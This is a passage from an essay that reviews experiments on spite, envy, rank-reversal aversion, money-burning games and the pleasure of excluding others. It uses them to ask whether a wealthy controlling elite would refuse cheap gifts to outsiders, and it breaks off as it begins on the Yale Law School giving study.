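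Perceived competition, a belief about how the world works, and social dominance orientation, a preference about how it should be, each had its own effect. This suggests that people make Vladimir's choice for at least two reasons.

The study supports only modest conclusions about elites. The students were all white and attended one university, the money was imaginary, and they would not have given any of their own. They had also just answered questions about dominance and ethnic competition, which may have influenced their choice. For the cheap-gift argument, the largest limitation is the set of options. Every row that gave minority organisations more than the 11-to-9 row did also ended the white organisations' lead. No row resembles the case of a controller who passes on a millionth of his wealth and keeps practically all of his lead.

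The link with social dominance orientation is also uncertain. In *Prejudice and "Vladimir's Choice" Among Israeli Arabs and Jews*, a later study of 100 Israeli Jews and 85 Israeli Arabs, the choice correlated only with the status of a person's group, not with social dominance orientation. The samples were probably large enough to detect a correlation as strong as the one at UCLA.

### Judging other people's gains as losses

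Policies that help a disadvantaged group without taking anything from the advantaged one more closely resemble a gift that takes little from the giver. *If you rise, I fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) reports nine preregistered studies, with 4,197 participants in all, of how members of advantaged groups judge such policies.

In the first study, 594 white Americans read about real inequalities in which they belonged to the better-off group. In one, white homebuyers had received about $386.4 billion in mortgage loans in a year and Latino homebuyers about $12.6 billion. Some participants then read a proposal to lend Latino buyers $7.3 billion more without changing the total for white buyers. Others read a proposal to lend Latino buyers $7.3 billion less, or to change nothing. All participants rated how the proposal would affect white buyers' chances of getting a loan, from −3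 (greatly harm) through 0 (no effect) to +3 (greatly improve).

The right answer in every case was 0 or close to it. After the increase, white buyers would still have received more than 19 times as much as Latino buyers, down from about 31 times. Yet participants on average thought that helping the disadvantaged group would harm their own group, and that hurting it would help their own. The table gives the average ratings from this study and three others.

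| Policy | Participants in the study | Average rated effect on own group |
|---|---|---|
| More for the other group, own group unchanged | 594 | −0.50 |
| No change for either group | 594 | +0.25 |
| Less for the other group, own group unchanged | 594 | +0.47 |
| More for the other group, with benefits for all of society | 393 | −0.33 |
| Less for the other group, with costs for all of society | 393 | +0.02 |
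| More for the other group, anyone in own group can still have the resource | 399 | −0.12 |
| More for the other group, some of own group will miss out | 399 | −1.06 |
| More bonuses for both teams, most for the other team | 496 | −1.00 |
| Fewer bonuses for both teams, fewest for the other team | 496 | +0.71 |

Most of these averages lie within one point of "no effect", so the typical error was mild. The pattern remained when Brown and colleagues reworded the question to make clear that it was about the group's own past chances rather than its chances compared with the other group. In another study, they told some participants that there were far more than enough resources for the policy, which made no significant difference.

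The last two rows come from a game with real bonuses. All 496 participants believed that a personality test had placed them in a team called the Rattlers, which had received 126 bonuses in previous weeks while the rival Eagles had received 79. Half considered a plan to add 5 bonuses for the Rattlers and 50 for the Eagles, making the totals 131 and 129. The other half considered a plan to remove 5 from the Rattlers and 50 from the Eagles, making them 121 and 29. The first plan improved a Rattler's chances of a bonus and the second reduced them, but participants rated the first as reducing their chances and the second as improving them. The average ratings of the two plans differed by about one standard deviation, which is large by the usual standards in psychology.

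Participants then voted, knowing that the votes would decide how many bonuses the researchers paid. The plan that benefited them won 46 percent of votes and the plan that harmed them won 42 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The Rattlers would have stayed just ahead under the beneficial plan, so the voters who rejected it were not trying to avoid being overtaken. They either misjudged what it would do for them or wanted to keep the wider lead.

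Outside the laboratory, Brown and colleagues surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California about Proposition 16, a 2020 ballot measure to allow affirmative action again in public jobs and universities. With each additional point of perceived harm to their own group, the odds that voters would oppose the measure nearly doubled. Perceived harm predicted votes better than political orientation or social dominance orientation did. University places are limited, so some voters may have judged the effect correctly, and the researchers do not call these answers mistaken.

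### A false belief or a preference for the gap

Two people can vote against the same free gift to others for different reasons. One wrongly believes the gift will leave him with less, and should change his mind when he learns that it won't. The other already knows this but objects because the gift shrinks his lead over the recipients, so better information gives him no reason to change his vote. Brown and colleagues think the first explanation has been neglected, and that people often experience a loss of relative advantage as if it were an absolute loss.

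In their study of access to resources, the average rating was −0.12 when the researchers said outright that anyone in the advantaged group who wanted the resource could have it, and −1.06 when they said that some would miss out. They emphasise that −0.12 is still below zero, and that the error also appeared among people who could recall the exact terms of the policy. But the error is much smaller than in the mortgage study, so a plain statement seems to correct most of it. The study does not show whether the people it reassured would then have voted for the policy.

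The bonus game does include votes, though the two explanations are hard to separate there. Participants who saw more harm in a plan were more likely to vote against it, as expected if the false belief drove the vote. But someone who disliked losing the lead might also call the plan harmful for that reason. The same people gave both answers in one sitting, so the correlation does not show whether the belief or the dislike came first.

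Another study suggests that the belief depends partly on who benefits. White men read about a policy that closed a gap in pay, loans or business funding without taking anything from those who were ahead. When the people catching up were also white men, or white homebuyers, participants saw almost no harm to those ahead (−0.13). When they were women or members of another ethnic group, participants saw slightly more (−0.32). The numbers were the same in both versions, so participants' feelings about the recipients seem to have affected their judgement of the harm. But the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

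The pattern also held when the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, so the mistake is not confined to people who favour hierarchy in general. Participants may still have wanted their own group to be ahead, since a Rattler might reject the idea that superior groups should dominate but enjoy having more bonuses than the Eagles.

In the final study, 492 participants, again all Rattlers, considered a plan to give the Eagles 50 more bonuses and leave the Rattlers' number unchanged. When they saw this plan alone, 65.7 percent voted for it. When they saw it beside a plan that would instead take 50 bonuses from the Rattlers, its support rose to 87.3 percent. Their belief that the first plan would hurt their own chances did not change significantly. Both plans shrank the Rattlers' lead by 50 bonuses, so the first may simply have looked better next to one that did so by taking bonuses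 from the Rattlers.

So people can vote for a gift while believing that it will leave them slightly worse off. Oddly, a plan that gave the Rattlers nothing did better, even when shown alone, than the earlier plan that gave them 5 extra bonuses. One possible reason is that this time the researchers had said they chose the winners at random. In the earlier game, participants may have thought their team had earned its lead.

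Controllers could find out what a gift would cost them more easily than any of these participants could. Their advisers, or an AI system, could calculate the exact cost, which would be negligible. A false belief about cost is therefore a weaker obstacle for them, unless they hold on to it because they dislike the recipients' rise. Knowing the cost would not remove a preference for the gap, like the one some of the UCLA students seem to have had.

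To measure how common that preference is, researchers would have to give people who are very far ahead of others the chance to approve or refuse a gift to those others. The gift would have to cost them nothing and leave them very far ahead, and researchers would have to check that they believed it was free. None of the nine studies did all of this, though experiments that let players pay to destroy one another's money have come closer.

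## Games in which players destroy money or refuse transfers that change rank

Surveys can only ask people what they would give up to hold someone else back, whereas in a money-burning game players can actually pay from their own winnings to destroy another player's, gaining nothing but the other player's loss. Zizzo and Oswald introduced the game at Warwick University in 1998 and reported it in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Their 116 players were mostly students, with a few ancillary staff such as switchboard operators.

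### Burning other people's winnings

Large screens hid the four players in each session from one another, and a computer paid them in experimental doblons worth 0.6 pence each. They first placed bets for ten rounds. In each round two favoured players received 130 doblons and the other two received 100, and they could stake any part of it. A bet had a one in three chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so betting left average earnings unchanged but spread them out. The favoured players then received another 500 doblons. Everyone knew that they were favoured because of their seats, which were assigned alphabetically by surname. At this point the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

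Each player saw all four players' totals and could destroy any part of anyone's money by paying 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session. Everyone decided once, simultaneously and anonymously. Neither an altruist nor a player who cared only about their own money would have destroyed anything, but 62.5 percent of players did, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings.

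The share of players who burned money did not depend on the price, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to deter most people. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 doblons at the lower prices to about 525 at 25 pence, where players spent almost 15 percent of their own earnings on burning. Few players seem to have misunderstood the game, because the share who burned hardly changed when Zizzo and Oswald left out ten people whose answers suggested confusion.

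The prices may have felt lower than they were, however, because balances could not fall below zero. Anyone who expected to lose everything could burn for free, and more than a quarter of players did go bankrupt. But bankruptcy was about equally common among burners and non-burners, so the zero limit probably explains little of the burning.

Most of the damage fell on the richer players. They had more to burn, so random burning would also have hit them harder, but the correlation between a target's wealth rank and how heavily a player burned them was 0.58 in the 1998 sessions, against only 0.16 in simulations of random burning. Zizzo and Oswald call a player rank egalitarian if she burns the richest of the other three at least as much as the second richest, and the second at least as much as the third. This described 81 percent of the poorer players and 71 percent of the richer ones. Burners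 mostly wanted to bring down the people at the top, unlike a controller who refuses a cheap gift and so stops those at the bottom from rising.

### Envy, unearned money and fear

Envy should lead a player to destroy the money of whoever has more, regardless of where it came from. Resentment of unearned advantage should lead a player to target gifts in particular. Fear might lead a player to destroy someone's money because he expects that person to destroy his.

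To tell these motives apart, Zizzo and Oswald estimated how much burning an extra doblon attracted when its owner had won it by betting and when its owner had received it as a gift. If players burned money only out of envy, the two amounts would be equal. The disadvantaged players burned gift money almost one for one and reacted much less to betting wins, which points to resentment. The advantaged players reacted about twice as strongly to betting wins as to gifts. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that the advantaged players expected to be attacked and retaliated in advance. One wrote afterwards that he knew he was "going to be fried by the other players", and so had fried them first. These estimates are suggestive at best, because nearly all the rich players had also received the gifts.

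In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo addressed the fear of being burned more directly. After everyone had decided, the computer carried out the decisions of only one player, picked at random. A player whose burning took effect could not be burned by anyone else, and so had nothing to avenge. Almost half of the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23 percent of the others' earnings. Both figures are lower than in the Warwick game, which suggests that fear of being burned caused some, but far from all, of the destruction there. Three in four players were again rank egalitarian.

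Resentment of unearned money could matter for the cheap-gift argument, because a controller who thinks he worked for his fortune might object to outsiders receiving theirs for nothing. Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000) compared players who had been favoured by chance with players who had not. The disadvantaged players again targeted arbitrary gifts, but the advantaged players did not care how others had gained their money. The advantaged players all knew that their own advantage was arbitrary, however, and few founders of large companies would describe their wealth that way.

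### Destruction with the usual reasons removed

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a game in which players had no inequality to correct or wrongdoing to punish. They paired 40 students at Tilburg University, who earned money by rating magazine advertisements. Each student rated a random number of advertisements per round, from one to three, so both partners could expect the same income. Each then chose how much of the partner's money to destroy, up to 80 cents. Destruction was free and brought no reward. Students kept the same anonymous partner for eight or ten rounds.

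In the open version, players saw exactly what their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, each player also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so the victim usually could not tell how much of the loss the partner had caused. Players destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and in 39.4 percent in the hidden one.

Abbink and Sadrieh interpret the hidden figure as a sign that people enjoy being nasty, but they acknowledge that some players may have expected their partner to destroy money and responded in advance, and that others may have wanted to end up ahead. The second motive is hard to rule out, because a player who expects equal incomes can easily come first by destroying some of the other's money. Abbink and Sadrieh reply that players with low earnings destroyed no more than the rest. This is evidence against a wish to catch up, but much weaker evidence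 against a wish to get ahead. Whatever the motive, the two players are equals, so the game resembles rivalry between two controllers more than a controller's view of an outsider.

Boredom may also have contributed to the destruction. Jeon and Mago's (2026) review of such games, in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, describes an experiment in which giving players something else to do significantly reduced destruction. Boredom would probably matter less among people who run an economy, because they would have plenty of other things to do.

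### Who will know

Hiding who destroyed the money protects that player from both revenge and shame. Abbink and Sadrieh's players met the same partner again, so they had reason to fear revenge when their actions were visible. A later experiment by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had only one round, so victims could not retaliate, and players had to pay a fifth of the amount they destroyed. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8 percent of players destroyed money when the victim would not know who did it, and 10 percent when the victim would know. Since revenge was impossible in both cases, the difference probably comes from embarrassment or conscience.

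Sharing responsibility has a similar effect. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, also in Jeon and Mago's review, the rate of destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided in a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. It fell again when members had to justify themselves to the group. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies of destructive behaviour in several kinds of game. They found that players destroyed about 15 percent less often when other participants could see their choices, although the estimate varied a lot between studies and was only marginally significant.

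This is a bad sign for decisions that a small elite makes in private. Refusing a gift is also easier to disguise than destroying money. If a committee of controllers fails to agree on a payment to outsiders, the outsiders may never learn whether one member blocked it out of spite or the plan ran into practical problems. Open votes might therefore help outsiders even if they couldn't punish a controller who voted against them, as long as controllers cared about their reputations.

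### When the victim cannot hit back

Outsiders who depend on a gift have little power to retaliate, so the most relevant games are those in which only one player can do harm. Jeon and Mago review several of these. In a first-strike game, a player can pay to knock out an opponent, who loses his earnings and cannot hit back. In one version, 77.8 percent of players struck when both could, but nobody did when only one could. In a simpler version, about half struck when both could and 4 percent when only one could. Rates were higher in two other games with one-sided power, at 15.5 percent in one and about 11 percent in the other, where destruction was free.

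The Abbink and Herrmann experiment gives a similar figure using a different method. In its hidden version, 56.3 percent of the people who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same. The others, about 11 percent of all players, destroyed money without expecting their partner to do so.

So between zero and one in six people will harm a stranger who poses no threat. Karakostas and colleagues found a higher average destruction rate of about 30 percent, but many of their studies gave players a reason to fear others or retaliate against them.

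Scarcity also seems to make people more destructive. In a field experiment in southern Namibia, which Jeon and Mago also describe, 40 percent of herders from poor grazing areas paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23.3 percent of those from better areas. Among herders who did not expect their partner to attack them, the figures were 22 and 7 percent. If scarcity is the cause, controllers should be less hostile than most people in these studies because they would live in extreme abundance, although some things, such as first place, stay scarce in any economy.

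Sixteen percent of the Namibian herders who destroyed money gave more than the median to a common fund in another game. A few researchers infer that some people like to have an effect on others, whether good or bad. A controller with this preference might be as satisfied by making a million people rich as by keeping them poor.

### Transfers that swap two people's places

People may also resist a transfer because it changes who is ahead, even when they have nothing against either person. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* with a "redistribution game". A participant decides whether to transfer a fixed sum from the richer of two other people to the poorer. The decision does not affect the participant's own money or rank.

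Suppose one person has eight coins and another has four. Moving one coin leaves them with seven and five, and moving three leaves them with five and seven. Both transfers cut the gap from four to two, so someone who cared only about equality would like them equally. But the larger transfer also reverses their ranks, so if people refuse it more often, they are protecting the ranking itself.

Adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer when it reversed the ranking. *Let them be equal, but not too equal*, a news report on the research, says that the team tested more than 1,000 adults and children from India, China, the United States and a group of isolated Tibetan herders. The herders, who trade little in markets, were exceptionally averse to reversals. Children began to dislike inequality between the ages of four and five, and reversals between six and seven.

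Xie and colleagues compare this aversion to the pecking orders that reduce fighting within some animal species. It differs from most of the motives in the burning games. Rank-egalitarian burners target the person at the top, while participants in the redistribution game leave that person there, sometimes accepting more inequality as a result. The Warwick players could all see that their ranking came from bets and the alphabet, and may have felt that it deserved no respect.

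The redistribution game does not test a controller who would lose her own rank. *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* reports a version with 55 online participants in which the decider's own rank was at stake. These participants were also averse to reversals, but self-interest was the stronger motive. With so few participants, the study is only preliminary evidence. If the result is right, people stop respecting the existing order when a reversal would benefit them. A controller about to be overtaken has no such incentive, because she would lose both money and rank.

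### The fear of coming last

Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014), in *Last-Place Aversion*, proposed that losing rank hurts most near the bottom, where the next step down is last place. They reported support from games and surveys. In the surveys, Americans who earned slightly more than the minimum wage were less likely to favour raising it, and people with incomes above the poverty line but below the median were less likely to favour redistribution. On this account, both groups oppose help for people just beneath them because they would then be among the worst off themselves.

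The survey evidence has other possible explanations. Someone who earns slightly more than the minimum wage may worry that raising it would lead his employer to cut jobs, including his own. *Last Word Not Yet Spoken*, a later reinvestigation, avoided this problem by holding the decider's income fixed and comparing changes to the income distribution that altered the decider's rank with similar changes that did not. It confirmed that people particularly dislike being last, but it also found that they dislike rank reversals at most levels. Being last therefore seems to be an especially painful case of a wider concern about rank.

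That wider concern is more relevant here, since no controller is near the bottom of society. But if controllers compare themselves mainly with one another, as Frank's view implies, one of them must rank last. The poorest member of an elite could then be its most reluctant giver, despite being richer than billions of other people.

### What a gift from far above would change

A small gift from someone far ahead does not reverse the ranking of giver and receiver. If Ada has 1,000,000 and Carl has 100, she would have to give him 499,950, almost half her fortune, before they were equal. A gift of 900 would leave her far ahead. The evidence on rank reversal and last place therefore gives controllers no reason to refuse outsiders a small share of their wealth.

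It does suggest two ways such a gift could meet resistance. One is among peers, where a controller who gives alone may fall behind a close rival, as Ada could fall behind Ben.

Controllers might also object to changing the order among outsiders, even with no stake in it, as many of Xie and colleagues' participants did. Giving only to the poorest could move them ahead of people who had been slightly better off. Giving every outsider the same amount would preserve their order, and controllers could afford it if the total were still a negligible share of their wealth.

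There is some evidence that advantaged players also destroy the money of people well below them, which is more worrying because those people don't threaten their rank. At Warwick, about 15 percent of the advantaged players who burned money burned the disadvantaged players at least as heavily as the other advantaged player. But that is fewer than ten people, and they may have been afraid of being burned themselves. In another experiment, which Jeon and Mago describe, people competed first and could then destroy each other's money. Winners did more damage to losers than other losers did. A follow-up attributed the destruction after such contests to both spite and fear of retaliation, so the winners may also have acted partly out of fear.

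Across all the studies that Karakostas and colleagues pooled, players who were ahead by luck destroyed money less often than players in equal positions, but did not destroy significantly less in total. The difference in frequency disappeared when the researchers looked only at money-burning and joy-of-destruction games and controlled for other features of the experiments. These results are weak evidence of restraint among the advantaged, and they do not support the idea that being ahead makes people crueller.

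Controllers might refuse more readily than these games suggest. A burner has to destroy money that someone already has, often at a cost to himself, whereas a controller only has to do nothing, which saves him a little. But burning a few pounds does not leave anyone in poverty, and people who find it amusing might hesitate if the victim's whole life depended on the decision.

Even a small spiteful minority could block a gift if the rules required everyone to agree. Suppose ten controllers are drawn at random from a population in which 11 percent would refuse any gift out of hostility, the rate in the one-sided game where destruction was free. If each controller can give alone, outsiders are almost certain to find a willing donor, but if all ten must agree, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will block the gift.

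## Experiments on the value of having what others cannot have

A gift can end exclusivity without changing the ranking, as Ada's did when it let Carl afford the sea voyage. The economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Kristóf Madarász of the London School of Economics have modelled the pleasure people take in exclusivity and tested for it with real purchases.

### A value that depends on unmet desire

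Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when someone else wants it even more than they do and cannot get it. They call this motive superiority-seeking. For one object and two people, i and j, the value of the object to i is:

vᵢ + α × max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are how much i and j would each enjoy the object for its own sake, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) is the strength of the motive. The second term, the superiority boost, is zero if j would enjoy the object no more than i does, or if j gets one too.

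Suppose Ada would enjoy a certain watch as much as 40 in cash, Carl would enjoy it as much as 100, and α is 0.5. If only Ada has the watch, it is worth 70 to her: 40 for her own enjoyment, plus half of the 60 by which Carl's would exceed hers. If someone then gives Carl an identical watch, hers works as well as before, but its value to her falls to 40. Carl has gained 100 and Ada has lost 30, even if the second watch cost nothing to make. If Carl would have enjoyed the watch only as much as 30, Ada would value hers at 40 whether or not he had one.

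The motive also makes owners reluctant to sell. It raises the lowest price Ada would accept from Carl for her watch from 40 to 70, and as α approaches 1, that price approaches 100, the most he would pay.

Superiority-seeking applies to objects and attributes but not to money, so Ada does not mind Carl's bank balance unless it lets him buy the watch. In the simplest version of the model, the boost an owner gets from others' unmet desire depends only on whoever wants the object most among those who lack it. A controller could then give watches to billions of people and keep the whole boost, as long as that one person went without. Imas and Madarász also consider a version in which the boost depends on the average unmet desire, so it shrinks as more people get a watch.

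The model does not explain whom people compare themselves with. Imas and Madarász have in mind siblings, classmates, colleagues and other contacts. If controllers compared themselves only with one another, as Frank's view suggests, they would get no extra enjoyment from outsiders' unmet desires.

### T-shirts for sale and at auction

In the first experiment, 118 people from a university pool earned $15 each in groups of four, six or eight. They could then buy a T-shirt designed for the experiments. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random between $1 and $15. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought a shirt at the price drawn. People do best by stating their true maximum, because their answer affects whether they buy but not what they pay. Everyone who bid enough could have a shirt, so nobody was competing for one.

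In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a 12-sided die to pick one, two or three people who would not be allowed to buy. The others were willing to pay $1.69 more on average than people in groups with no exclusion, an increase of nearly 50 percent. The median doubled, from $2.50 to $5.

Imas and Madarász estimate from these results that α was about 0.9, but they put little weight on the figure. Participants may have overestimated how much others wanted the shirt, and excluding people in front of everyone may have strengthened the effect.

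In the second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions in which each group bid for a single shirt. The highest sealed bid won, and the winner paid that amount. When the researchers barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60 percent more on average than six bidders did in groups with no exclusion. Having fewer rivals would normally lower bids, and when everyone could take part, bids were indeed lower in smaller groups.

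Imas and Madarász used the bids to simulate how much a seller could expect from each kind of auction.

| Group size | Bidders left after exclusion | Expected revenue if everyone bids | Expected revenue with random exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | $1.70 | $4.04 |
| 6 | 4 | $3.03 | $4.14 |
| 8 | 5 | $3.84 | $4.68 |

In another version of the auction, the researchers barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and told everyone so. Bids were then similar to those in groups with no exclusion. If people were not seeking superiority, bids should have been higher than under random exclusion, because the keenest people were still bidding. Random exclusion raised bids more than excluding the least keen did at every group size, but the difference was statistically significant only in groups of six.

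### When the excluded people want it less

The third experiment tested more directly whether the excluded people's desire mattered. Imas and Madarász recruited 446 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each $10 they could use to buy a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Participants first rated how much they wanted the print. They then learned that three other people might also be able to buy one, and stated the most they would pay in each of three situations. The computer would flip a coin for one, two or all three of the other people, and anyone whose coin landed on heads could not buy a print. For one participant in ten, the researchers actually carried out one of the situations.

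Some participants learned that the other three wanted the print at least as much as they did, and some learned that the others wanted it no more than they did. The table gives the average amount each group would pay.

| Coins flipped | Others want it at least as much | Others want it no more |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.67 | $3.33 |
| Two | $3.99 | $3.20 |
| Three | $4.35 | $3.24 |

Each extra coin significantly raised the price people would pay in the first group but made no significant difference in the second. Another group, who learned nothing about the others, behaved much like the first, though the effect was slightly weaker.

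This contrast is the paper's most important result because both groups faced the same coins. Three other possible reasons for paying more should have affected both groups: participants might have felt lucky not to risk exclusion themselves, focused more on the print because of the talk of exclusion, or taken that talk as a sign that prints were scarce. Participants in the first group might also have thought better of the print because others liked it, but this cannot explain why they would pay more as the number of coins rose, since they knew others liked it in all three situations.

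A taste for owning rare things is harder to rule out with this experiment alone. People with that taste would also care less about barring someone who wanted the print less, since that person might not have bought it anyway. But each auction had a single winner whether or not anyone was excluded, so a taste for rarity cannot explain why random exclusion raised the bids.

In the group whose rivals wanted the print at least as much as they did, 51 percent of participants preferred exclusion, meaning they would pay more with three coins than with one. Another 29 percent would pay the same and 20 percent would pay less. Those who preferred exclusion would pay $2.44 more. When rivals wanted the print no more than participants did, only 26 percent preferred exclusion.

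### Why a seller might turn customers away

If exclusion makes buyers pay more, a seller may profit from it. Suppose two people value a watch at 40 each and a third values it at 100. A seller who knows this can charge each of them that amount and earn 180. If α is 0.9, she earns more by refusing to sell to the third person, because the other two will then pay 94 each, or 188 in total. Imas and Madarász prove that a monopolist who does not know what each customer would pay can also always earn more by turning some away at random, provided α is above zero and there are enough customers.

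Their fourth experiment tested this with 100 people, again using an art print. Each person stated the most they would pay if all 100 could buy one, and if only 60, chosen at random by a computer, could. The median rose from $4 to $6. If each print cost at least $2 to supply, the seller would have made more profit from 60 potential customers than from 100.

This may give controllers a commercial reason to exclude outsiders. A controller who sold places in a private city to other controllers might charge more for them if outsiders longed to live there. But profit would be a weak motive for people who already had almost everything, unless they used it to compete with their peers.

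### Veblen effects and the platinum card

A high price also excludes people. Economists call it a "Veblen effect" when demand for a good rises with its price. The usual explanation is that an expensive good displays its owner's wealth. Superiority-seeking offers another explanation, which the watch example illustrates. Suppose Carl can spend no more than 50. At a price of 45, he buys a watch and Ada doesn't, because it is worth only 40 to her. At a price of 60, he can't afford one, which raises the watch's value to Ada to 70, so she buys it. In a town with one Carl and three Adas, the higher price would raise sales from one watch to three.

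The same example shows how a gift of money could bother someone who does not care about money for its own sake. If Carl receives 20, he can pay 60 for a watch, and Ada's watch becomes worth 40 to her again. Controllers could respond by buying more expensive things, which would be easy because they are so much richer than everyone else.

The display explanation implies that a fake diamond nobody can tell from a real one should do just as well. Imas and Madarász point out that nobody longs for a fake, so owning one gives no superiority boost. Their account also covers luxuries people enjoy in private, such as a painting in a closed gallery. They do not deny that display matters too.

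*Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) found that customers of an Indonesian bank were willing to pay to display status. The bank's platinum card normally required an annual income of about $35,500, and only a tenth of the bank's card customers qualified. Callers offered one group of gold-card holders an upgrade to the platinum card. They offered another group the same benefits at the same price, but on a card that looked like the one they already had. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered only the benefits.

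Spending records from 2,492 other customers suggest that people wanted the card to be seen. Platinum holders with the lowest credit limit made about 18 percent of their transactions in places such as restaurants, bars and cinemas, compared with about 11 percent for gold-card holders with the highest limit. Platinum holders did not seem to eat out significantly more often, and almost half of them also had another card that would have given them cash back. But customers did not receive their cards at random, so people who cared more about status may have been more likely to get a platinum one.

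A second experiment took place shortly after the bank lowered the income requirement for the platinum card to about $21,300. Callers asked existing platinum holders whether they would upgrade to a planned "diamond" card, which cost slightly more and had the same benefits but a different design. Of those who heard only about the new card, 21.6 percent said yes, compared with 40.5 percent of those who also heard that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card.

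That result comes from only 93 people. In the first group 11 of 51 accepted, and in the second 17 of 42 did, a difference that was not quite statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The callers also told the second group that banks now gave platinum cards "to nearly anyone", which may have exaggerated the change. The new platinum holders were also relatively well off, since the typical card customer earned about $4,260 a year and was already in the top 15 percent of urban incomes. The experiment therefore fits a concern about people just below oneself better than a concern about the poor.

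Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the platinum card became a weaker signal of wealth. Imas and Madarász argue that existing holders may instead have lost the pleasure of owning something that others wanted and couldn't afford. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but they have different consequences for outsiders. Controllers who want to display their position need only a visible mark that outsiders lack, while those who seek superiority need outsiders to want something and go without it.

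A laboratory experiment suggests that people care about comparison even when they cannot show off. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, a preliminary paper by Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), participants could spend their earnings on digital decals whose only use was comparison with others in their group. Participants spent more when the others could see who had bought what, but they also bought decals when their purchases were anonymous.

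The model that best fits Freer and colleagues' data is encouraging for the cheap-gift argument, because each further step ahead of someone matters less. In their illustrative numbers, moving from level with another person to one unit ahead is worth 0.45, while moving from nine units ahead to ten is worth only about 0.002. Someone very far ahead would therefore hardly notice losing a little of that lead. Exclusivity, however, can be lost all at once, because a single gift can be enough to let an outsider have the good.

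### Paying for exclusion and choosing it

In Imas and Madarász's experiments, a die, a coin or a rule set by the researchers decided who would miss out, so participants never had to choose whether to exclude anyone. Someone who would pay $2 more for a print because others can't buy it might still refuse to bar them personally. Imas and Madarász acknowledge that social norms may stop people from openly paying for exclusion. Controllers would have to choose whether to exclude others, although they could often do so quietly by leaving an existing barrier in place.

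The purchases were also small, and the participants came from a university pool or volunteered online. It is unclear whether a boost of a dollar or two on a cheap print would grow to a large sum for a controller's most valued possessions or stay trivial. Among the Indonesian customers, demand for status seemed somewhat stronger at lower incomes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and none of them was close to being a controller.

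Choosing kind people as controllers might not help much, because a controller could be generous with money and still enjoy having something that others cannot get. Imas and Madarász repeated part of their third experiment with 150 people and found that neither altruism nor cooperation was related to a preference for exclusion. The preference had a small correlation (0.16) with willingness to punish people who had contributed to a common fund.

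How people regard themselves may affect how much they want status goods. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 405 people online to write about either an achievement they were proud of or a film they had seen, then choose between gift certificates. Of those who wrote about a film, 15 percent chose $400 to spend at Armani over $500 at Old Navy, a cheaper clothing shop. The share was about 8 percentage points lower among those who wrote about an achievement. Perhaps secure people need fewer marks of status, but writing about an achievement may have affected the choice in other ways. Among those who wrote about a film, people with higher self-esteem were no less likely to choose Armani.

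### What controllers might keep for themselves

Superiority-seeking gives controllers little reason to withhold food, housing or ordinary medicine. In the basic model, the boost depends on how much more someone else would enjoy a thing than its owner does, and people's need for food probably varies less than their taste for a particular painting. The owner must also be able to withhold the thing. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* (2023), Imas gives designer handbags and access to a country as examples, and says the model doesn't work for a public park that everyone can enter.

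Some things would remain exclusive even if controllers wanted to share them. A painting has only one original, and *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) gives the example of priority in a queue, which loses value as more people buy it. Controllers could keep such things for themselves and still let everyone else live in comfort.

Human work may be another scarce good. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects scarcity to move towards goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, and he links this to the desire for exclusivity and status. Controllers who wanted handmade furniture or human waiters would have a reason to pay outsiders well. But outsiders who already had plenty might not want the job, so a controller who valued being served might prefer them to need it, as Carl did before Ada's gift.

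The greater danger concerns valuable things that controllers could provide to everyone at little cost, such as a treatment that slows ageing or access to the most capable AI. Imas and Madarász expect better goods to produce stronger Veblen effects, because people want a Ferrari more than an ordinary Nissan. This suggests that withholding a treatment everyone wanted badly could be especially satisfying. In their basic model, however, Ada gets no boost from a treatment that Carl wants as much as she does, and most people probably want a longer life about equally. They also mention a version in which any unmet desire adds to the boost, even if the owner's desire is just as strong, which would give Ada a reason to keep the treatment from Carl. The art-print experiment lends some support to the basic version, since barring people who wanted the print less had no significant effect.

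Controllers who mainly wanted to be recognisable as an elite could reserve a title or style of dress for themselves, as rulers did when they forbade commoners to dress like their superiors. The diamond card was a similar distinction, because platinum holders could move up to it without taking any benefits away from the new customers. Controllers could also keep a badge while outsiders received the treatment, but this would satisfy a controller who sought superiority only if outsiders still wanted the badge.

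## How the rich divide money when tested

Hardly any participants in the experiments so far were rich, and none had real power over the others. If wealth or power makes people begrudge others more, those experiments understate how often controllers would refuse a cheap gift. A few researchers have therefore tested wealthy people or students who are likely to become wealthy and powerful.

### A giving game at Yale Law School

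The best-known of these studies is *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), by the economists Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela and Shachar Kariv and the Yale law professor Daniel Markovits. They compared 208 Yale Law School students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under from a broadly representative panel, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). They also tested two "intermediate elites", one of Berkeley undergraduates and one of panel members with graduate degrees and household incomes above $100,000.

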